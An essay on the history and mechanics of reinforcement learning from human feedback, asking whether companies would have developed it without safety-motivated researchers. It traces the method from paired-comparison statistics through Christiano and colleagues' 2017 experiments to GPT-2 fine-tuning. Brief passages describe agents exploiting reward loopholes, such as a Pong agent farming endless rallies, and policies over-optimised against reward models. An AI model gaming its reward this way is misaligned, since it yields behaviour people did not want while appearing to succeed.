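# Would AI companies have learned from human preferences without safety research?

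## Learning from human preferences, and what it means to ask who else would have developed it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two outputs and pick the better one, engineers fit a model that predicts those choices, and the system then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the model predicts people will prefer. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it named RLHF as the training method. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that have since used it in their language models.

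Much of the early work that applied learning from human preferences to large neural networks came from researchers who worried that advanced AI might pursue goals nobody intended. People who ask whether AI companies would have developed the method without them, and how much later, usually want to assign credit or blame. Some people concerned about AI risk think the research made chatbots profitable and so hastened the danger, while others count it among safety research's few practical successes. Both views depend on the work's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If companies would have had the method within a few months anyway, the researchers deserve little credit or blame.

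### How the method works

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing. In a video game, this can be the score. Most of what people want from a machine has no such number, and a badly chosen one can cause problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) describes agents that exploit loopholes in their reward, getting a high score for behaviour that nobody wanted. But people can often recognise a good result even when they can't define it or produce it themselves, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses that ability to build a reward.

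The standard example for language models is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow written requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training, which began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers to about 13,000 prompts. This stage is better seen as preparation for RLHF, though Lambert counts it as the first step. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did without it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, when they trained simulated robots and game-playing agents. The core of RLHF has three steps.

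To collect comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the next step has to predict probabilities rather than fixed verdicts.

**Fit a reward model.** The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Engineers usually make it out of a language model by replacing the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. A formula that statisticians have used for ranking since the 1950s connects scores to choices. Write rA and rB for the scores of answers A and B. Then

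P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. Exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) is about 2.7, so the model predicts that 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 88%, of people would choose A. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(rA) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))), which depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 103 and 101 would also give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

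Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the engineers compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the contractor in the example picked A, the penalty is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. If the contractor picked B, it is −ln 0.12, about 2.1, and the adjustment lowers A's score and raises B's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. In the example, this would lower the prediction from 88% to 84%.

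**Engineers train the policy against the reward model.** In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step, which needed no human labels. A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can score any number of new answers. But it only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained too hard against it will produce answers that score well but that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy drifted from the fine-tuned model it started as. Engineers can also collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat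 the process.

Supervised fine-tuning alone is simpler and cheaper than RLHF. It trains a model word by word towards one given answer, whereas RLHF, as Lambert explains, works on whole answers and also gives the model information about what to avoid. A large part of the counterfactual question is whether a company would have wanted those advantages enough to look for RLHF.

### Three worlds without safety research

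"Without safety research" can describe at least three different worlds, and two people may disagree about the answer only because they have different ones in mind.

In the mildest scenario, the 2017 paper is missing and nothing else changes. The researchers who wrote it still work at OpenAI and DeepMind and hold the same views. Kaufmann and colleagues trace a closely related proposal, in which an agent gets feedback on only part of its experience, to a 2016 text by Paul Christiano, and they note that Dario Amodei and others discussed it the same year. Christiano and Amodei both co-wrote the 2017 paper. Without it, someone on the same teams would probably have published something similar before long. The loss is small almost by construction because the research community is still there, so an estimate of the loss reveals little about that community's value.

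Suppose instead that safety-motivated researchers had done other work from 2015 onwards, such as mathematical theory. Far more of the work on learning from human preferences would disappear. InstructGPT was a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, and Ouyang and colleagues took their procedure from two earlier OpenAI papers, one on continuing text in a given style and one on summarising text. Filan (2021) recounts that Christiano, who is also an author of the InstructGPT paper, went to OpenAI to research alignment after his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team. The academic literature on learning from preferences would remain, as would the language researchers who were using human feedback in translation and dialogue, and companies with products to improve. If several of these were each on course to produce the method, its appearance was overdetermined,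 and removing one group changes little. Economists of charity would call this a question of replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the work if these researchers had not.

In the most drastic version of the question, concern about safety plays no part in the founding and staffing of the companies. Tom Brown, an author of the 2017 paper, is also the first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3, and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Without such people, or if they had been in the field for other reasons, large language models might have arrived at a different time or come from different companies. Since GPT-3 might not have existed, we can no longer ask how long companies would have taken to train it on preferences.

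For most purposes, the useful comparison is with a world in which the researchers do something else, because a funder decides which research to pay for and rarely whether OpenAI exists. The comparison also depends on what the researchers do instead. A researcher who moves into ordinary machine learning could still discover the method by accident, while one who leaves for philosophy will not.

### Whether, when and in what form

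Whether the method would have appeared at all is the least informative part of the question, because the answer depends so much on the definition. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) called its subject preference-based reinforcement learning, a field that two academic groups had started independently in 2011. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the name RLHF came later and that the two terms still overlap in use. If any reinforcement learning from comparisons counts, the method existed before safety researchers took it up. A narrower definition matters more for chatbots. It covers only fitting a reward model to human comparisons and using it to train a large language model that the public then uses.

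It can also differ in timing. A speed-up is how much earlier a result came than it otherwise would have, and a speed-up in research doesn't always make products arrive sooner. If a method is ready three years before any company has a use for it, a two-year delay would make no difference to customers, but it would set back researchers who needed the method for their next step by the full two years. This may be true of RLHF, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people. The work could have mattered a good deal for later safety research and hardly changed the date of ChatGPT, or the reverse if RLHF was exactly what companies lacked in 2022.

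Companies can learn from human preferences in several ways, so a yes-or-no answer leaves out which methods they would have used. A company could fit a reward model and use it only to select the best answers for further imitation. Or it could skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, a 2023 technique that trains the language model directly on human comparisons. Lambert describes current post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text, as a mixture of imitation, preference methods and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Without the 2017 paper and its successors, companies might have adopted these methods in a different order, or adopted only some of them.

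The instructions to the judges are also part of the form. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, but in their final evaluations they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They also noted that a business customer might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want. The same formula would work just as well with comparisons that recorded which of two answers kept the user longer. So even if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and just as soon, they might have used it to reward something different.

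### Whose work counts as safety research

Any answer has to sort past work by motive, and the two central papers show how difficult that is. Christiano and colleagues begin with a practical problem: reinforcement learning had succeeded where the reward was well specified, but many tasks lack such a reward. Overcoming this limitation, they write, would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". In the next paragraph they connect the same problem to concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems, citing Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aim to increase the positive impact of language models by training them to do what a given set of people want, and warn that alignment failures could have more severe consequences in the longer term. In a footnote they acknowledge that companies commonly fine-tune models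 on human data before deployment, but say those companies want a model that performs well on their own use case, not progress in aligning general-purpose models.

A person who wants AI systems to be both useful and safe may have two reasons for the same project, either of which would be enough, so the project might go ahead unchanged without the concern for safety. An author list can't show whether it would. For example, John Schulman is an author of the InstructGPT paper and also led the work on the general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm that the paper used in the last step, but neither fact shows what he would have worked on if nobody had talked about alignment.

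The most workable rule is to count work as safety-motivated if its authors wrote at the time that they hoped to reduce risks from advanced AI, whatever other benefits they named. The 2017 paper qualifies, and so does the InstructGPT paper, though it gave more space to present-day usefulness. The rule misclassifies some work in both directions, since researchers write introductions with employers and reviewers in mind, and an alignment team has every reason to mention alignment. Later recollections are more detailed, but researchers who have seen the results are more tempted to defend or regret their work. When Christiano (2023) explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* why he had worked on the method from 2017 to 2020, ChatGPT had already been released, and he was also answering arguments that the research had done harm overall.

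### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can rerun the years from 2015 to 2022, so all the evidence is indirect. Earlier literature shows which ingredients were available, but not whether anyone would have combined them at scale. Parallel work by researchers outside the safety community comes closer to a direct test, provided they had not read the 2017 paper. Experiments can measure how much performance a company would have lost by using a substitute, which indicates how hard it would have searched for something better. Ouyang and colleagues ran one such test by comparing InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public collections of language tasks. Adoption dates show how fast companies moved once the method was public, but a company that followed quickly may have been close to inventing it or may only have been good at copying. Participants know what their colleagues were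 considering, but they have reputations at stake. The history of simultaneous discovery gives a rough idea of how long a second discoverer takes. It probably underestimates the wait, because people who are a few years from a result tend to drop the project when somebody else publishes, leaving no record of how long they would have needed.

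## Ranking models and preference-based reinforcement learning before 2017

The two parts of RLHF developed separately. Over much of the twentieth century, psychologists and statisticians worked out how to turn comparisons into scores, and in 2005 search-engine researchers trained a neural network to do it. From about 2009, a few academic groups began training robots and simulated agents on human judgements instead of a hand-written reward. By 2012 most of the ideas behind the 2017 paper were in print, though the groups had only tried them on small problems.

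### From handwriting samples to chess ratings

In 1927 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting samples or children's drawings. People who compare the same two samples on different days sometimes change their minds, and Thurstone used that inconsistency to measure how far apart the samples are. He supposed that a sample makes an impression that varies around a typical value each time a judge looks at it, and that the judge picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. The choices will then split nearly evenly if the typical values are close together, and almost always favor one sample if they are far apart.

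Thurstone defined his scale so that the impressions follow a bell curve, which let him convert a share of wins into a distance. In the simplest case, where impressions of every sample vary equally and independently, he found the point on a bell curve below which that share lies, then multiplied its distance from the mean, in standard deviations, by 1.414. If A beats B 76% of the time, the point is about 0.71 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by 1.414 gives about 1, so A's typical value is one standard deviation of the impressions above B's.

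The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve instead of the bell curve. Every item has a positive strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the formula used in reward models. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry didn't know about when they found the same model in 1952.

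Others derived the Bradley–Terry model from different starting points. In 1955 I. J. Good started from the rule that odds multiply. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B beats C three times as often as it loses, then A should beat C six times as often as it loses. Logarithms turn that multiplication into addition, so each item can have a score, and the logarithm of the odds is the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Duncan Luce derived the model in 1959 from an axiom about choice that also covers more than two options. Arpad Elo's chess ratings are closely related. Hamilton and colleagues list more than twenty derivations, including some of their own and one based on the playground game of conkers. They add that the logistic and bell-curve versions usually give very similar results in practice.

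So many people found this formula independently that it can't have been what was missing. Anyone who wanted to learn from comparisons in 2015 could have taken it from the standard literature. But a known method can go unused for a long time. Hamilton and colleagues report that research on paired comparisons developed little for almost 25 years after Thurstone and Zermelo. Thurstone later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that he had been puzzled for many years that psychologists showed so little interest in his measurement methods.

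### RankNet

A chess rating belongs to one player, and the model cannot rate a player who has never played. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it must compute the score from the answer itself. Web search had the same problem, because people can rate only a tiny fraction of pages. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, solved it at Microsoft with a neural network called RankNet, which takes a numerical description of a query and a web page and returns one number. The search engine sorts pages by that number.

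To train RankNet, Burges and colleagues ran it on two pages for the same query and subtracted one output from the other. They used the difference to compute the probability that the first page belongs above the second, and then a penalty. Engineers now use the same formulas for reward models. Burges and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry's paper, but they found it too restrictive to assume that each page has a fixed underlying strength, since no set of strengths can make one page certain to beat another.

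Burges and colleagues used 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, with up to 1,000 pages per query and 569 features per page. People had rated some of the pages from 1 (a poor match) to 5 (an excellent one), originally to evaluate search results. The researchers made about 3.5 million training pairs from these ratings and some unrated pages, which they treated as poor results. The network had ten hidden units and fewer than 6,000 adjustable parameters, and took just under six hours to train on one 3 GHz machine. On a measure where a perfect ordering scores 1, it scored 0.488, against 0.460 for the best competing method. A version with no hidden layer scored 0.477, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

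So a company had trained a neural network with the 2017 paper's pairwise loss twelve years before that paper, for ordinary commercial reasons. It had not asked people for direct comparisons, although Burges and colleagues did suggest collecting several people's preferences on each pair. A larger difference from RLHF is that RankNet was a reward model whose scores were not used to train another model. A search engine uses the scores to sort pages that already exist, while in RLHF the policy learns to produce new outputs that score higher.

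### The first agents trained on human judgements

In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, an early system that did train an agent this way. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, and the system learns a reward function from those signals. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged it as a forerunner, but noted that its tasks were simple enough for an agent to learn good behaviour quickly. TAMER's signals are not comparisons, but they imply some. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017) that everything the trainer approved of ranks above everything the trainer disapproved of.

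Zucker and colleagues (2010) used explicit comparisons, in which an expert said which of two situations was better. The two groups that started preference-based reinforcement learning as a field presented papers in 2011 at the same European machine-learning conference. One group, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag of Université Paris-Sud, wanted to program swarms of robots. A swarm's goal is a collective behaviour, so nobody can write down the reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do, but an observer can tell which of two attempts went better.

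The other group, which included Weiwei Cheng and Johannes Fürnkranz, used a simulated cancer treatment as one of its tests. The agent chose one of four drug doses each month for six months, and had to shrink a tumour without poisoning the patient. Wirth and colleagues explain why comparisons suit medical problems like this. A designer wants the agent to avoid the patient's death above all else, but standard algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so somebody has to make up a finite one. Comparisons avoid this problem because a doctor only has to say which of two outcomes is worse.

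A year later, Cheng and Fürnkranz's group extended the work in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz et al., 2012). The agent tries every available action in a sample of situations, following its current policy after each one to see how it turns out. For each pair of actions, a classifier learns from the results to predict which is better in a given situation. The classifiers then vote, the agent takes the winning action, and the cycle repeats with the improved policy. The method has no reward model, and it needs a simulator that can start from any chosen situation. The program derived the preferences from numbers it calculated for each attempt, without any human judgments.

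### APRIL step by step

The method from this period most similar to RLHF is APRIL (active preference-learning based reinforcement learning). Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed it to need fewer answers from the human expert than their earlier method required.

In each round, the agent shows the expert one new attempt at the task, called a trajectory. The expert says only whether it is better or worse than the best trajectory so far, which gives the agent one bit of information.

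To learn from the answers, the system has to describe trajectories in numbers. It groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the fraction of time the agent spent in each. If there are two clusters and the agent spent 60% of its time in the first, the description is (0.6, 0.4). The trajectory's utility, which corresponds to the reward model's score, is a weighted sum of these fractions. With weights of 2 and −1, the utility is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. A second trajectory with the description (0.3, 0.7) gets −0.1.

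The system chooses the weights with a ranking support vector machine. For every answer, this method tries to put the preferred trajectory at least 1 point above the other, and it charges a penalty for any shortfall. If the expert preferred the first trajectory in the example, the gap is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.1. Once the gap reaches 1, the penalty is zero. The fitted weights minimise

½ × (sum of squared weights) + C × (sum of penalties)

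where C, which Akrour and colleagues set to 100, determines how much the answers count against the preference for small weights. The logistic penalty in RankNet and in RLHF does a similar job, but it never quite falls to zero, and it comes with a probability that the expert will choose one trajectory over the other. APRIL's utility has no such interpretation.

The agent then chooses what to show next. After a handful of answers, many sets of weights fit equally well, and some would rank a candidate trajectory above the current best while others would rank it below. Ideally the agent would go through every set of weights that fits, take the utility of whichever of the two trajectories those weights favour, and average the results. A high average means the candidate has a good chance of being an improvement. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so APRIL approximates it by fitting the weights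 twice, once as if the expert had preferred the candidate and once as if the expert had not. It adds up the utility of the winner in each case, giving more influence to the hypothetical answer that fits better with the earlier ones. An evolutionary search then adjusts the policy to find behaviour that scores high on this measure, and the agent demonstrates that behaviour to the expert.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two tasks. One was a harder version of the cancer problem, with a continuous range of doses over twelve months. The other was the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill within 1,000 time steps. Small neural networks chose the actions, with 397 parameters for the cancer problem and 37 for the car. In both tasks APRIL needed about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration.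 A general-purpose optimiser did not reach the same performance. Inverse reinforcement learning took only two rounds on the cancer problem and about seven on the car, but it started with a successful example.

A program gave all the answers. For the cancer problem it preferred the treatment with the lowest final sum of tumour size and toxicity, and for the car it preferred the attempt that reached the top soonest or came closest. Real experts get tired and contradict themselves, so we can learn little from 15 consistent answers about how many a person would have to give. APRIL may also struggle with larger problems. In a separate test, choosing questions at random became more competitive with APRIL's careful selection as Akrour and colleagues increased the number of dimensions from 10 to 100.

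Christiano and colleagues said they followed the same basic approach, and described the rewards in earlier work as linear in hand-coded features. The rewards were linear, but APRIL's features came from automatic clustering, which required no knowledge of the task. Hand-coded features were common elsewhere in the field.

### Real people and larger problems

Also in 2012, Wilson and colleagues published a method that learned from comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, and Christiano and colleagues later modelled their own way of collecting feedback on it. The method searched for the policy whose behaviour would most resemble the preferred stretches. To allow for mistaken answers, it passed the difference in resemblance through a bell curve, much as Thurstone had done with handwriting. It chose pairs by looking for policies that disagreed strongly, or for answers that would most change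 its estimate of the best policy. It measured resemblance by ordinary geometric distance, which works badly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. The feedback was again synthetic.

In a preliminary survey from 2013, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth and Fürnkranz complained that it was still unclear what exactly preference learning was. The later survey by Wirth and colleagues covers about fifteen methods published between 2010 and 2016, and Akrour or Fürnkranz co-wrote the papers on about half of them. Most of the tests used standard toy problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with preferences derived from a known numerical reward. Typically, 5 to 40 comparisons were enough to find the best policy.

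A few projects did involve people. Jain and colleagues (2013, 2015) taught a robot, mostly in simulation, to move household objects sensibly, for example by keeping a knife away from a person or a glass of water away from a laptop. They defined 35 tasks, and users corrected the robot by picking the best of five proposed movements or by supplying a better one. The robot's utility function was linear in features the researchers had chosen. In 2015 Kupcsik and colleagues trained a real robot arm to hand a bottle to people who were sitting, walking or running. Their method could represent more complicated preferences than a linear function could, but it was impractical for policies with many parameters.

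The largest data set, with 2.12 million preferences, came from chess. Wirth and Fürnkranz extracted the preferences from published games in which commentators had marked moves and positions as good or bad. Their program approached the quality of a hand-built evaluation function, but it learned weights for only 15 predefined features. As with RankNet, the researchers could build millions of training pairs because people had already made the underlying judgements for another purpose.

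By 2016 the field had most of the RLHF training loop. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) noted that earlier methods for continuous control needed a model of how the world responds to actions, which is often unavailable. Their method didn't need one. It learned a reward from comparisons, improved the policy against that reward, collected a new comparison and repeated the process. It lacked a deep neural network, but it could still learn a non-linear reward by using a kernel, a mathematical device that requires a lot of computation on large problems.

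### Dialogue before chatbots

Some of the early work concerned conversation, the use that later made RLHF famous. Sugiyama and colleagues (2012) had numerical ratings of human dialogue. According to Wirth and colleagues, Sugiyama's group turned the ratings into preferences, as RankNet had done with web pages, and learned a linear function that ranked the better-rated conversations higher. The dialogue system used this function to choose its next action, and it did better than conventional reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning. El Asri and colleagues (2016) learned a reward directly from scores. Christiano and colleagues cite them among earlier work on learning from human ratings or rankings.

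These papers make it hard to argue that only safety researchers would have thought of training a conversational system on people's opinions of it. But the systems were much more limited than chatbots. Sugiyama and colleagues needed a finite list of conversational states and actions, and a known model of how one state leads to another. Their system could choose from a fixed set of moves but couldn't compose a sentence. With so few options, a linear function may have been enough.

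### Why the field stayed small

Judging by what the researchers wrote at the time, this was not safety research. Akrour and colleagues wrote about robots and received money from a European swarm-robotics project. Burges and colleagues wanted better search results. The 2017 survey cites a 2016 AI safety paper by Amodei, Christiano and others for its example of a cleaning robot that covers up dirt instead of removing it, but by then the field was at least five years old. The idea of learning a reward from comparisons and training an agent on it clearly didn't depend on concern about advanced AI.

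It is much less certain that anyone in the field would have applied the method to large neural networks. Nobody in the survey had done so by 2017, six years after the two groups' 2011 papers. How strongly this suggests that they wouldn't have done it later depends on why they hadn't yet.

A shortage of computing power can't explain the missing reward model, since one ordinary machine had handled 3.5 million pairs in 2005. Computing power matters more for the agent, which may need thousands of hours of simulated experience to learn a video game. Even with enough hardware, researchers in 2012 would have lacked reliable algorithms for training deep networks by reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues used two algorithms that other researchers had published in 2015 and 2016. Before then, the academic groups had little to scale up to, so their small experiments are almost no evidence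 of how ambitious they were. They had at most two years in which they could have done the same work before Christiano and colleagues.

Researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning might have taken longer to adopt deep networks, because they were used to treating human answers as scarce. APRIL was designed to ask fewer questions, and with 15 answers a linear utility is a sensible choice, because a deep network has far too many parameters to fit. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues acknowledged that the 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind paper had overcome the scaling problem, but objected that it needed too many preferences. Someone had to decide that hundreds or thousands of comparisons were worth collecting. The survey also recommends borrowing from deep reinforcement learning to handle more complex tasks, which suggests that the Darmstadt group would have tried it eventually. But Wirth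 and colleagues submitted the survey in December 2016 and revised it in November 2017, after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper appeared, so that paper may have prompted the recommendation.

Lack of demand probably mattered as well. Microsoft had a search engine to improve and a stock of human ratings, and it trained a neural network on them as soon as its researchers saw how. Nobody was selling robot swarms or automated cancer dosing, so no company had a reason to pay for thousands of comparisons of how they behaved. The two explanations imply different dates for when the method would have appeared without safety research. If the main obstacle was the lack of deep reinforcement learning, other researchers would probably have combined it with preference learning within a few years of 2015. If the main obstacle was lack of demand, the method could have waited until a company had a product whose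 quality only people could judge, which for language models means around 2020 or later.

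## What safety-motivated researchers did between 2015 and 2020

In 2015 Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, proposed training AI systems on predictions of human ratings. Over the next five years he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the method work on simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI then applied it to language models. Their papers describe the experiments, and Christiano's 2023 essay is the main source for what happened between the papers.

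### Christiano's proposal and his reasons

Christiano's 2015 post used a question-answering system as its example. The usual way to train one is to have people write a database of questions and good answers. He considered having people score the system's own answers instead, so that it would learn from the kinds of answers it gives. The drawback is that scores for one system's answers are not much use for training another, and as a system improves, its answers change and people have to score the new ones.

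He suggested training a second model, an evaluator, to predict the ratings, and using its predictions to train the question-answering system while both kept learning. He wasn't sure whether the evaluator should score answers or compare them, but noted that a scoring scale would need constant adjustment as the answers improved, while comparisons would keep their meaning. People could also focus on rating the most informative cases.

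All of this had precedents in preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano described the evaluator as a very straightforward idea that would probably be hard to get working well. He expected the research to be close to existing machine learning, and wrote that it would be better to use existing techniques if they turned out to be good enough.

His interest in the problem came from his view of how to make advanced AI safe. He explained in 2023 that he thought the simplest plausible strategy was to have people judge an AI system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system to act in ways they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to fail eventually, because people can't always tell what the consequences will be. He hoped to fix that with more elaborate schemes such as iterated amplification, in which a person judges an AI system with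 the help of several copies of it, so that the judge stays more capable than the system. All these schemes need expensive human feedback, so nobody could try them until the basic version worked. He also thought few other researchers would take an interest in the failures of a method that nobody had built.

Christiano recalled that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many of those working on alignment, thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. If he was right, few people outside his circle were about to try it. But he wrote this years later, about an informal sample of his own contacts, and the claim makes his project look more original. Two earlier texts give his account some support. In a 2015 post, he called the expense a definite obstacle to experiments at the time. Wirth and colleagues also objected to the number of preferences,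 which shows that people outside his circle had similar doubts.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered a project that used a program in place of the human judge, which would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

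In Christiano and colleagues' system, the three steps of RLHF ran at the same time. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. The person could choose either clip, call it a tie or say that the two were impossible to compare. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average.

The agent needs a reward for each moment in a clip, so the reward model scored every moment separately and added up the scores to predict which clip the person would choose. Suppose one clip has three moments with scores of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and another has scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2 and 1, so the usual formula predicts that the person will pick the first clip about 73% of the time. From thousands of overlapping comparisons, the model can learn which moments people like, even though nobody rated the moments individually.

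The reward model was an ensemble of three neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The agent's reward was the average of their predictions. To choose which pairs of clips people would compare, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three networks' predictions differed most.

Agents learned eight standard simulated robotics tasks, such as making a jointed figure run or keeping a pendulum upright, without access to the true reward. After 700 human comparisons per task, they did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though less consistently. On all but one task, people's answers were between half as useful and fully as useful as those of a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. People's answers were more useful than the program's on a task with a four-legged robot. The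 instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided the agent better than the bonus for standing that the benchmark's designers had written into the reward.

The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. Most agents improved substantially. In the driving game *Enduro*, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns a reward. People rewarded progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback did better than the same algorithm trained on the game's own score. In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, the agents never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, even when a program made the comparisons instead of people. The agent trained by people on *Q\*bert* failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.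 Each result with human feedback came from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little.

The researchers also taught agents some behaviours for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour. With similar amounts of feedback, another robot learned to run on one leg, and an *Enduro* agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them.

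To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time, using a program instead of people to judge the comparisons. Collecting all the comparisons at the start hurt performance most visibly. The reward model then had no data on situations that the agent reached later, and the agent exploited the gaps. In *Pong*, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Judging single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons. Predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari. Choosing the questions carefully made performance worse on some tasks.

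The most important result for the sceptics was probably the cost. Training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that because the two costs were so close, there was little left to gain from asking people fewer questions.

### What was new in 2017

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour's group. Their training cycle, formula and method of collecting feedback came from earlier work, and they used existing reinforcement learning algorithms with mostly standard settings.

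The main contribution of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was scale. The researchers used a deep network as the reward model, which worked directly from the pixels of a video game, and trained it alongside the agent without pausing either one. By showing people short clips instead of whole attempts at a task, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times as much human time. They also collected comparisons from real people who knew nothing about the algorithm.

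It seems that another group with experience in deep reinforcement learning could have made the same changes without being worried about AI risk. Christiano and colleagues placed their work in a recent trend of scaling up reward learning, and cited several papers from 2016 and 2017 that had scaled up methods based on demonstrations. The safety motive better explains why this group chose the problem in 2017, when most of the people Christiano had asked thought it wasn't worth trying.

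### From video games to language models

Christiano wanted to move on to language immediately. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a language model researcher at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype with an LSTM, the type of neural network most language models used before the transformer. The results weren't promising enough to scale up. The team already had the method, the motive and a recent success, so the failure suggests that the quality of language models was now holding the work back.

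Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with human feedback and go on to debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. He was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to study it. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. Christiano had hoped to have a language version by the middle of that year, but later judged his schedule too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure while other researchers at OpenAI were still developing GPT-2.

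DeepMind's researchers also continued this work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and five co-authors, two of whom had worked with him on the 2017 paper, made the method the centre of a research agenda. They proposed using feedback to learn what the user wants, and separately training an agent to achieve it.

In September 2019, Irving's team published its results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Workers hired through the labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four possible outputs. The team otherwise followed the 2017 method, but added the drift penalty that InstructGPT later used, an idea it took from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in music and dialogue.

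The first tasks were to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 human choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for the cheerful style and 86% for the descriptive one. They also preferred the cheerful model 77% of the time to one trained to score highly on an automatic classifier of positive and negative reviews. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement over 5,000.

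The other tasks were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, with 60,000 human choices for each. Judged by the labellers' preferences alone, the method beat every alternative except a very crude one.

| Summaries compared with the trained model's | Trained model preferred, Reddit posts | Trained model preferred, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on example summaries | 97% | 80% |
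| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

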